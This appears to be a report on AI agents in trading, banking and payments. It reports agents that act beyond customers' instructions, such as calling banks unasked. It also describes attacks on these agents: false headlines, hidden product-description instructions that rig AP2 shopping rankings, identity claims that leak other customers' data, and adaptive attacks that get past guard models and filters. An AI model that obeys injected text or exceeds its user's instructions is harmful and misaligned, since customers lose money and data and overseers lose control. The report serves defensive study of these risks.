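None of the seven code releases enforces a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model. A stop-loss is an order to sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent for managing risk, but the released code contains neither.

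Markets used to place fixed limits on trading decisions. Wang and Saxena blame these systems' shared choice to hand the decisions to a language model without keeping those limits outside the model. The systems also let outsiders write much of what the model reads.

The ratings are less informative about commercial products. A paper may leave out a control that a working system has, and none of the released programs can send an order to a broker. A firm that adapted one would have to write the code for sending orders, and could add limits at the same time. The researchers expect commercial systems to have the same weaknesses because these systems have a similar structure and put speed first, but the researchers could not inspect them.

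### Three models and a false headline

To find out what harm the missing controls could cause, Wang and Saxena tested three recent models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each model managed 300 shares in a company and received recent prices. In half of the cases it also received an unsourced headline that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

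The models received one headline at a time. A real feed would also contain other news, which might have made them less likely to sell. DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline instead reported a chief executive's resignation or a lower profit forecast, and when the prompt included analysts' summaries and a risk manager's advice.

The researchers then replayed four old hoaxes. All three models sold everything in response to the Emulex press release. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold after the Associated Press tweet and after a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna almost always held its shares in both cases, and usually wrote that the report needed confirmation. It had not written this about the press release, so its caution depended on the kind of report.

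Gemini apparently recognized the fake Associated Press tweet from its training, which makes old hoaxes a doubtful test of how it would handle new ones. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name in the tweet with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. With the original name restored, it sold in only 28%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax.

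A model can also seem resistant to manipulation because it rarely trades. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distorted cryptocurrency prices instead of news and scored 12 models on returns and risk. Seven scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 in all four conditions, which ranged from clean prices to false signals aimed at common trading strategies. The researchers think these models probably traded very little or held what they had, so there was hardly any behaviour to manipulate.

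Among the models that traded actively, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 also kept steady scores, but Gemma3-27B fell from 62.7 with clean prices to 34.2 when the researchers added random noise. It scored 55.2 with deliberate false signals. Each model had only six cryptocurrency tasks and one run, so these differences could partly be chance. *TraderBench* does not measure resistance to false news, but its results are a good reason to check how often an agent trades before accepting that it is robust.

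### Many agents selling at once

A single investor who sells 300 shares barely affects the price, so Wang and Saxena simulated a market for one stock worth $100 a share and added up to 800 agents, each making the same choices as one of the three models. Each agent decided every four minutes, at staggered times. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and bought faster the further it fell.

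Without agents, the false SEC headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, whichever model the agents followed. When agents followed DeepSeek's choices, 200 of them caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5% within the hour) in 92% of runs, and 300 or more caused one in every run.

The price fell so far largely because the agents sold so quickly. The 400 agents owned 120,000 shares. When an ordinary seller sold the same number over ten minutes, or 200 shares a second, the price fell by only 2.6%. The simulated buyers bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100, so they could absorb those sales once the price had fallen by about $2.50. The agents sold nearly as many shares in four minutes, or about 470 a second. By the same arithmetic, the price would have to fall by almost $6 for buyers to absorb them. The fall in the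 simulation was even larger, probably because the orders came in blocks of 300 and the model made prices more sensitive as trading became more volatile.

The agents could also do harm when nobody had planted a story. DeepSeek tended to sell after large falls if the shares it held had already lost money. In a crash that began elsewhere, 400 agents that traded this way deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so its agents made no difference in that crash.

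Real firms may react alike because they use the same models and read the same news. Twelve of the 15 published designs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Using different suppliers may help less than expected, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. When the researchers mixed their three models in one simulated market, 200 agents still crashed it in 92% of the headline runs.

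Varying the agents' timing helped more. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 did so in 97%. Real agents do not share a clock, so this version is probably more realistic than the main one.

All of this evidence about language models comes from simulations. The losses of 2000 and 2013 happened in real markets, but before agents built on language models existed. Wang and Saxena simulated a thinly traded share. Selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes was enough to lower the price by 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash every time. That is only about 1% of Robinhood's reported agentic accounts, but those customers would all have to own the same share and use agents that reacted in the same way. A crash in a small company's shares is therefore much easier to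 imagine than one in the whole market, although the Bank of England warned in 2026 that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown.

### Limits, more sources and human traders

A trading firm may have safeguards that these simulated agents lacked, such as limits on position size, comparison of several sources and employees who notice mistakes. The simulation tested versions of the first two, as well as the trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's choices.

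| Protection | After the false headline | In a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Position cap, and a halt for any agent that has lost 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

A position limit alone does little against a false report of bad news, because selling shares the investor already owns does not exceed it. The models were given a 600-share limit and still sold all 300 of the investor's shares. The limit is more useful when a false report makes an agent buy. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its available $20,000, and a lower cap would have reduced that amount.

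Loss limits helped in the simulation only if they stopped the agent from trading. A conventional stop-loss sells the shares instead, and the first sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger more. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

Fixed rules can limit losses even when false news misleads the model. *TradeTrap* (2025) tested two trading agents by feeding them coordinated fake news. The agent that adapted its strategy to the news lost part of its return, and its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 4.34 to 3.20. The agent that followed a set procedure kept stable returns, although the fake news still influenced its decisions. This supports the part of the firm's objection that concerns limits outside the model.

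The case for using several sources is weaker than it looks in the table. The second-source rule worked perfectly because the researchers assumed that no other source would repeat the false headline. Real news outlets copy each other, and an attacker can post the same story from several accounts. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Checking the sender's name would probably not have stopped the earlier hoaxes either, because they arrived through a hacked news account, a press-release service and verified accounts.

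Using several models does not provide several independent sources if they all read the same false report. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, attacks succeeded 74% of the time against a group of models that debated the decision as equals, but 9% of the time against a group arranged in a hierarchy. The way a firm combines its models' opinions can therefore greatly affect its vulnerability.

Whether a person can intervene in a trade depends on how much authority the agent has. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only gives advice and people make every trade, so a trader who doubts a headline can stop the order. At the highest, people set general goals and limits but do not approve individual trades, so the trader will probably learn of the sale afterwards.

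Other traders also limit the damage by buying when a share becomes too cheap. With twice as much of this buying in the simulation, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did. These buyers brought the price back within minutes, but they did so by buying the agents' shares at the low price. With 400 agents and no protection, the investors whose agents had sold lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings.

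## Agents that bank and pay for customers

Robinhood invited customers to connect their trading agents, but in October 2026 American banks complained that their customers were giving outside agents access to accounts without the banks' permission, usually by sharing a password. The complaints came a few weeks after Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for its user. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes that launch as the probable trigger for the restrictions that followed.

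### What Axios, Reuters and the banks each said

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article on the news site Axios, that major banks had detected unapproved agents working inside customer accounts. Her unnamed sources said the customer had generally given the agent permission and a login. They also said some agents had contacted call centres or attempted actions that appeared independent of the customer's instructions.

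The claim about instructions is the weaker of the two. According to the same sources, many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, and a bank that doesn't see the customer's instructions can hardly know that an agent exceeded them. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives one example, an agent that called a bank to complain without first asking the account holder. Mills told CBS that the agents had not hacked or emptied accounts and were largely doing what their users wanted without the bank's permission.

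*US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Dunya News, attributes the claim about independent actions to Axios. Reuters' own two sources said only that banks were blocking agents from operating inside accounts and making transactions. A person in the banking industry also told Reuters that nobody could call such transactions unauthorised if the customer had shared the login.

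Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer losing money in this way, and Axios did not say how many accounts were affected. In less careful later commentary, Fong, a Hong Kong technology commentator, stated as fact that agents had attempted unauthorised transactions.

The banks themselves have mostly described their rules. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on 13 October that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and the bank. Citi said it does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, according to Mills's sources, but its spokesperson said the bank had seen no "rogue AI agents".

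Only the broker Charles Schwab gave a count of blocked attempts by major agents. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. He told Reuters that this was not many. The firm can count only the agents it recognises, so the true number may be higher.

The banks' security argument for keeping these agents out may be right, but they also have a commercial reason, because current accounts are their cheapest source of funds. National Law Review cites a warning from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that agents could move idle money from current accounts, which pay about 0.1% interest, to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. One estimate is that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. According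 to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, JPMorgan is building its own cash-moving service.

### Why a correct password no longer shows who is acting

Banks accept a password as evidence of identity because only the customer is supposed to know it. Once an agent has the password too, a successful login could come from the customer, from an agent doing what the customer asked, or from an agent doing something else. The bank's systems give the same permissions in all three cases.

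A second factor helps less here than it did against the Instagram thieves, who didn't have the owner's phone. A customer who wants the agent to finish a task may give it the code. If the agent works in the customer's browser, it also uses the customer's usual device and location.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, distinguished agents that a user has authorised from rogue agents, and said that most of the activity Axios described was "in no way cyberattacks". That seems a fair reading of Axios's report. But prompt injection creates a case between the two, in which a stranger steers an agent that the customer has authorised. An outside agent that reads a customer's transactions will also read payment references written by strangers, like the one that misled bunq's assistant. If the agent has the customer's password, it might be able to make a payment. None of the October reports describes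 such an attack.

### What an access token changes

An access token lets a customer give software some access to an account without giving it the password. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. The customer asks to connect the agent to the bank, and the agent's software sends the customer to the bank's own login page.
2. The customer logs in there and chooses which accounts to share and what the software may do with them.
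3. The bank issues the software a token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions and no others.
4. The software includes the token in every request. Ordinary code at the bank looks up the permissions and refuses anything outside them.
5. The customer or the bank can cancel the token at any time, and the password stays the same.

Fong wants banks to adopt this method faster, and mentions both OAuth, a common standard for such tokens, and an interface from the Financial Data Exchange, an industry group. Many banks already give budgeting apps read-only access. Someone with a read-only token can view an account but can't move money, which a shared password might allow.

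| | Shared password | Read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees | A login by the customer | A request from named software |
| What the agent can do | Almost anything the customer can do online | Read the accounts the customer selected |
| What a stranger's injected text could cause | A payment, unless another check stops it | A leak of account data or a misleading summary |
| How the customer ends the access | By changing the password | By cancelling the token |

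Mother Jones reports that Muse connects to accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between banks and apps. Many users give Plaid their bank password, while others approve the connection through the bank's portal. Customers may not notice which of these methods they are using.

The protection comes from the permissions the bank sets, not from the connection technology. Schwab plans to let agents look up balances and do research through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. MCP does not make a connection read-only, as IBTimes UK points out, so Schwab itself has to refuse transactions.

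A token that permits payments is better than a password, because the bank can identify the agent, set a limit and withdraw the permission. But the bank can't tell from the token whether the customer wanted a particular payment.

### Who bears the loss

Several banks' contracts make customers responsible for what their agents do. Under a Chase agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access to an account authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's new terms, in force from 24 November 2026, allow customers to use agents "at your own risk", treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and disclaim any duty to monitor what agents do. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported the change on the day it took effect.

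These terms make no exception for an agent that misunderstood the customer or followed a stranger's injected text. In both cases the customer agreed to the access but not to the payment. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that a bank's warning does not automatically override federal consumer protection law, which may cover some unauthorised electronic transactions. The outcome could depend on whether a court considers a payment authorised because the customer shared the password. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of those laws and lead to litigation.

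A customer who loses money may also recover little from the agent's supplier if the supplier's terms cap liability, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms do.

Other firms are trying to reduce losses before a dispute arises. Bank of America and agent developers are working out who would be liable for a payment, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, and the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account. Robinhood puts the risk on the customer, but its agent accounts keep the agent's funds separate, set limits and include a switch to stop the agent, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A customer who puts $500 in such an account knows roughly how much the agent could lose at most.

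To settle a dispute fairly, the bank would need to know what the customer had asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a conference of the payments company The Clearing House, reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

### A purchase under AP2 with the customer present

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to supply that missing record. It centres on mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user authorised. Anyone with the matching public key can verify who signed a mandate and whether anyone has altered it since. Google released version 0.1 in 2025, mainly for purchases that the customer approves in person, and version 0.2 in April 2026.

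*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol's five roles and the order in which they act. Suppose a customer wants basketball shoes for outdoor courts and will pay up to $120.

1. The customer tells the shopping agent what to buy.
2. The agent contacts a merchant and puts together a cart.
3. The merchant signs the finished checkout, which fixes the contents and the price.
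4. The agent asks the credential provider, the company that looks after the customer's payment details, which payment methods are available, and selects one.
5. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate will show the merchant that the customer authorised this purchase, and the Payment Mandate will show the payment companies that the customer authorised this amount.
6. The trusted surface, a screen that no language model runs, displays the content to the customer. When the customer agrees, software signs both mandates with the customer's key or with a key that a trusted agent provider holds.
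7. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
8. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed in step 3. The merchant's payment processor then verifies the credential and settles the payment.
9. The merchant and the payment side issue receipts, which together with the mandates form a record for any later dispute.

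Both mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so a thief who copied the Payment Mandate for the shoes could not use it to pay for a television.

### The same purchase with the customer absent

In version 0.2, the customer can leave before the agent has found anything to buy. In that case, each mandate has an open form, which sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed form, which authorises one finished checkout.

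The customer might approve open mandates for one pair of basketball shoes, in one size, for at most $120, from either of two shops. The trusted surface displays these limits, and the signed mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. After the customer leaves, the agent builds a cart and the merchant signs the checkout as before. The agent then fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its key. The merchant and the credential provider each receive the open and closed mandates that concern them and check that the purchase is within the customer's limits.

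An absent customer therefore authorises the payment before the cart exists, rather than after seeing the shoes as a customer who is present would, and the agent uses its judgement to decide anything the limits leave open.

### A product description that changes the ranking

That judgement depends partly on text that sellers write. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested what a dishonest seller could do with such text. They built a shopping system that followed version 0.1 of the protocol, with four agents for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider. All ran on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. The customer was present, the data were synthetic, and every trial began with the same request for outdoor basketball shoes.

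In the first attack, the seller hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The seller had no access to signatures, payment details or the agent itself. The agent never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten trials without the attack, but it ranked the seller's product first in all ten trials with it. In six of those, the ranking clearly contradicted what the customer wanted, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly suited the request, so it is less certain that the hidden instruction caused the ranking.

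In the second attack, the attacker was a customer who typed instructions meant to obtain other people's details. The system disclosed another account's data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. In a typical failure, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else without verifying it, then fetched that person's data.

Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rates precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 100% for ten successes in ten, and from about 3% to 56% for two in ten. The first test also measured only the ranking, not completed purchases, and a customer who was present could still have refused the shoes.

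The data leak is weaker evidence about AP2 than the ranking problem is. Debi and her colleagues let a language model decide whose details to fetch, but the protocol does not require a credential provider to work that way. If ordinary code had tied each request to the logged-in account, claiming to be someone else would have had no effect. The ranking problem has no such simple fix, because the agent's job is to choose between products and it has to read about them to do so.

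### Valid signatures on the wrong shoes

A hypothetical purchase shows how these attacks can affect a customer who is no longer present. The customer asked for shoes that last on outdoor courts. The agent drafted limits on shoe type, size, price and shops, but left out durability on outdoor courts. The customer glanced at the summary on the trusted surface, saw the right price and approved it.

One of the two shops sells an indoor shoe for $118, with hidden text in the description that makes agents prefer it. The agent reads the page, puts the shoe in the cart and signs the closed mandates. The merchant and the payment companies then run their checks.

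| Question | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer approve the open mandates? | The signatures are valid | Pass |
| Did the right agent sign the closed mandates? | The key matches the one in the open mandates | Pass |
| Is the seller on the customer's list? | It is one of the two shops | Pass |
| Is the purchase within the limits? | Basketball shoes, the right size, $118 | Pass |
| Do both mandates belong to this checkout? | The hashes match | Pass |
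| Has anyone used these closed mandates before? | No | Pass |
| Will the shoes last on outdoor courts? | No party examines this | No check |

The customer still has the wrong shoes, even though nobody forged or altered anything. In their requirements for the protocol, Aviv and colleagues say that verifiers must enforce the limits in a mandate, but they do not assume that those limits faithfully represent what the user wanted.

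A more carefully worded mandate would only partly solve the problem. If it had included "for outdoor use", someone would have had to check the product against that condition using the seller's description. The payment companies can work out for themselves whether $118 is less than $120, but not whether a rubber sole will survive asphalt. Similarly, a lender can't tell from a payslip alone whether the salary on it is real.

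If the customer had stayed, the trusted surface would have shown the chosen shoe before payment, and an attentive buyer might have noticed that it was for indoor courts. But that surface shows the cart, not the better shoes that the agent ranked lower. Even when buyers are present, a seller would probably succeed in selling many of them a product that is merely overpriced or second-best.

### The 48 threats in version 0.2

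Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to version 0.2, including manipulated product text. The possible attackers are customers, merchants, outsiders, and the companies that develop or run the software. A dishonest customer could approve a purchase and later deny it. Some threats involve stolen keys or faulty verification and would exist without any language model.

The danger also depends on how a company sets up the system, so the researchers rated each threat for each of five architectures. In the simplest, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent. In another, both agents get their data from the same MCP server. An attacker who controls that server can give both agents the same false price, so neither will notice a discrepancy. In a marketplace, the customer authorises a purchase based on the marketplace's name, but an unseen seller may supply the product and the price.

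The ratings use a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. It combines a conventional severity score for software flaws (CVSS, from 0 to 10) with an agent score (AARS), which is the sum of ten features such as autonomy and tool use, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1:

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) / 2 × 0.97 × 1.0

The researchers applied the factor of 0.97 because the attacks have been demonstrated but are not yet known from real use, and the factor of 1.0 because they assumed no defences. For text that poisons the agent's context before the mandates are signed, they gave a CVSS of 8.3 and an AARS of 6.5, which produces a score of 7.2, in the high range (7.0 to 8.9).

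Eight of the 48 threats scored above medium in at least one architecture. This count is only a rough guide, because small changes in raters' judgements can alter it. If a rater lowered one of the ten features by half a point, the score for poisoned context would drop to 6.9, which is medium. The comparison between architectures is more informative. Reusing a valid mandate scores 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 with several, because several agents can use the same authorisation at the same time.

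No complete public deployment of AP2 was available to attack, so the researchers built a testbed covering all five architectures. Mao and colleagues likewise described AP2 in early 2026 as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. The five demonstrations on the testbed cover all eight high-rated threats. They show that the attacks can work against an implementation of the protocol, but they don't measure how often the attacks would succeed against a company's live service with its own fraud controls.

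### What a signed limit caps

According to Aviv and colleagues, the protocol's specification treats every role that a language model performs as a potential attacker. Other parties therefore enforce the customer's limits. Even an agent misled by hidden text in a product description can't use this mandate to spend $5,000 or to pay a shop that is not on the list, provided the verifiers do their checks and the keys stay secret.

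This is much better than a shared password, which would let a deceived agent spend whatever the account and the bank's own controls allow. A signed mandate is also the kind of evidence that Bankrbot lacked when it paid out Grok's tokens.

A spending cap limits each customer's loss, but a dishonest seller can collect from many customers. If hidden text leads 10,000 agents to pay $20 too much for a pair of shoes, the seller gains $200,000 without exceeding anyone's limit. Customers are unlikely to complain about losing $20, and each purchase looks normal to the payment companies.

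Customers also set the cap. An open mandate can allow repeated purchases up to a total budget, which suits someone who wants an agent to buy groceries every week. A looser mandate lets an agent do more without interrupting its user, but it also lets a deceived agent waste more money. According to PYMNTS, consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase. Always asking removes much of the convenience that version 0.2 was meant to add. A sensible compromise might be to let the agent make small, returnable purchases on its own and require approval for the rest.

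A spending limit in the mandate does not prevent non-financial losses, such as the exposure of other customers' data in the second test by Debi and her colleagues. It also does not help if an attacker gets the agent to draft the limits badly, for example by adding a shop to the list, and the customer approves them without reading closely.

In a dispute, the signed record helps a customer whose agent went over the limit, because anyone can compare the two mandates. It also helps an honest merchant whose customer denies having ordered anything. But the buyer of the indoor shoes may be worse off than with no record, since the merchant can produce a valid authorisation for basketball shoes at up to $120. The retailer Target already treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise. A customer can usually return shoes, but if the agent booked a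 non-refundable flight on the wrong day, the customer would have to argue that a valid mandate did not express what they wanted, and the only evidence might be their conversation with the agent.

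## How often attacks succeed in tests

Most of the attacks described so far are single incidents or demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often. A bank choosing between models or defences needs to know both. Researchers run many attacks on the same tasks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on the model and on how hard the testers try.

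### 856 attacks on simulated financial work

*FinVault*, published in January 2026, applies this method to finance in 31 simulated workflows, including approving a personal loan, reviewing a cross-border payment and assessing an insurance claim. In each workflow, an agent uses tools to read and change database records, while the simulation enforces permissions and keeps an audit log.

The workflows contain 107 vulnerabilities modelled on real breaches of financial regulation. Some let an attacker get an approval by fraud, and others expose customer data or hide an action from auditors. Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote the first attacks, language models produced variants, and security experts checked the results by hand. The set has 856 attacks, using eight techniques for each vulnerability, and 107 honest requests.

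Software checks the agent's tool calls and the resulting database changes to determine whether an attack succeeded. This is more reliable than reading the agent's reply, because an agent can write that it has approved a loan without changing the record.

The researchers tested ten models. The table gives the attack success rate for six of them, both overall and in three of the six business areas. The last column shows the share of vulnerabilities for which at least one of the eight techniques worked.

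| Model | Credit and lending | Insurance | Compliance and anti-money-laundering | All six areas | Vulnerabilities exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 41.3% | 65.2% | 52.1% | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 12.0% | 36.6% | 34.9% | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.2% | 26.8% | 28.1% | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 7.4% | 20.6% |
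| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7% | 4.5% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 26.2% |

Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed against half of all attacks and did worst in insurance. The researchers suggest that insurance work leaves more room for interpretation, exceptions and claims of urgency, while lending follows numerical thresholds. This explanation doesn't fit every model, since both Claude models failed more often in anti-money-laundering work than in insurance.

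The comparison with lending is also doubtful because the seven workflows grouped under "credit and lending" include an insurance-claim review, an investment adviser and an analysis of suspicious transactions, according to the paper's appendix. The low figures in that column are therefore weak evidence that loan decisions are safer than insurance claims.

The differences between models are large enough to remain credible despite these doubts. The researchers attribute the Claude models' results partly to their stricter separation of the developer's instructions from the user's text, because of which orders to override the instructions worked 3.7% of the time on Haiku and 64.5% on Qwen3-Max. The Claude models also tended to ask for clarification where other models acted on an ambiguous request. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the differences between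 suppliers are now more informative than any single rate.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

Because *FinVault* has eight attacks on each vulnerability, it can also show how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 7.4% of attacks. If the eight attempts on a vulnerability were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.074)⁸ ≈ 46%,

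so about 49 of the 107 vulnerabilities should have fallen. Only 22 did, or 20.6%.

The successes were therefore clustered. By the paper's figures, 63 attacks succeeded against Sonnet, an average of almost three for each of those 22 vulnerabilities, while none of the eight techniques worked on the other 85. An agent that misunderstands a compliance rule will probably accept several excuses for breaking it, so an attacker who has failed a few times may do better to try a different workflow than to keep rewording the same request. The bank could stop most of the attacks that worked by repairing a small number of workflows.

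Attacks succeeded less often on average against Haiku than against Sonnet (57 successes versus 63), but they exploited a larger share of the vulnerabilities (28 versus 22). Haiku therefore looks safer against an attacker who tries one attack at random, and Sonnet against one who tries them all. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the test doesn't establish which model is more secure.

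A bank should usually care more about the share of vulnerabilities, because a fraudster can often submit another application or start another chat. Even that figure is a minimum, because it counts only what eight prepared techniques achieved, and others might succeed where those failed.

### Guard models and honest customers

One common defense is a guard model, a second model that screens inputs or outputs for attacks. *FinVault* tested three. Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 61.1% of attacks but also flagged 29.9% of honest requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged fewer honest requests (12.1%) but detected only 22.1% of attacks. The older Llama Guard 3 flagged honest requests more often (43.9%) than attacks (37.4%).

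These error rates cause more trouble in practice because most customers are honest. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them attacks. Llama Guard 4 would flag about six of the attacks and miss the other four, and it would also flag about 2,990 honest requests. Staff would have to examine nearly 500 alarms for each attack they found.

Like bunq's filters, guard models miss attacks that look like ordinary business. *FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested LlamaFirewall, a Meta security package with two scanners, on *FinVault* attacks. One scanner, PromptGuard, let through all 311 steps it checked. It looks for typical injection phrases, but these attacks relied on forged documents, confused identities and false authority. The other scanner, which uses a larger language model to judge whether the agent is still doing its proper task, flagged 158 of the 311 steps for human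 review.

Jia and colleagues designed a four-step defence for finance, also called FinHarness, to examine each action before it happens and keep a record of earlier suspicions.

1. Ordinary code scores the customer's message for warning signs, such as a large amount, pressure to act quickly or a reference to an approval that nobody gave.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, code scores that as well. A payment without any prior verification gets a high score.
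3. The software takes the higher of the two scores and adds it to those of the last four steps. If the total is above 1.0, GPT-4o judges the proposed call. Otherwise a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, does.
4. If the judge considers the call unsafe, the software blocks it. If the judge is uncertain, the software shows the agent the warning signs and lets it refuse, change its plan, ask a person or continue.

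The running total matters for attacks in which no single step looks very suspicious. In one example, a company sought approval for an invoice of 20 million yuan for vague consulting services. Each of the five steps scored only 0.22, and a weaker judge that considered each step separately approved the request. The scores added up to 1.1, so FinHarness called the stronger judge, and the agent passed the case to a human.

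The researchers compared this defence with others on 107 attacks and 107 honest requests. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini in every case.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the agent's compliance instructions | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness with the stronger judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o judging every step, without FinHarness's rules | 17.8% | 36.4% |
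| LlamaFirewall, if every alarm ends the case | 5.6% | 26.2% |
| A version of GuardAgent | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| A version of InferAct | 0.9% | 8.4% |

FinHarness cut successful attacks from 41 to 16, and the agent approved only two fewer honest requests. The two strictest defences in the table stopped nearly every attack, but with them the agent approved only 9 of 107 honest customers. A lender can't judge a defence by its attack success rate alone, since refusing everyone would bring that rate to zero.

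FinHarness only slightly reduced the number of honest requests approved, but the agent approved just 44 of the 107 even without it, as the first row shows. The small reduction is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the defence might block more legitimate requests in a system that normally approves almost all of them.

Much of the benefit also seems to come from having any capable model check each action in advance. When GPT-4o judged every step without FinHarness's rules, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time, compared with 15.0% for FinHarness, a difference that could easily be chance. The rules helped more clearly when the stronger judge also checked every step, which took 646 calls to that judge instead of 138. Running the judge after each tool call instead of before it raised approvals of honest requests to 46.7%, but by then a payment would already have left the account.

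Jia and colleagues warn that their results do not show robustness against an attacker who knows the rules and thresholds. They ran each case once, with attacks written before FinHarness existed.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Testing with a fixed set of attacks understates the risk, because developers can prepare for those attacks and an adaptive attacker will devise new ones. The US AI Safety Institute demonstrated this in January 2025 with a test of agent hijacking, in which injected text makes an agent act for the attacker. The strongest known attack worked in 11% of cases, while the strongest new attack, which testers had developed for that model, worked in 81%. The model dates from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but later work has repeatedly found the same gap.

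The broadest study is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, software proposed a text, scored the result, kept the most promising versions and tried again. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

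Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. On a standard set of attacks, success rates were as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks raised them above 95% for both defences. Adaptive attacks were similarly effective against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected orders, where the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attackers got past three filters, PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

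MELON, a defence that relies partly on secrecy, runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Keeping the method secret gave little protection, since attackers who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew its design.

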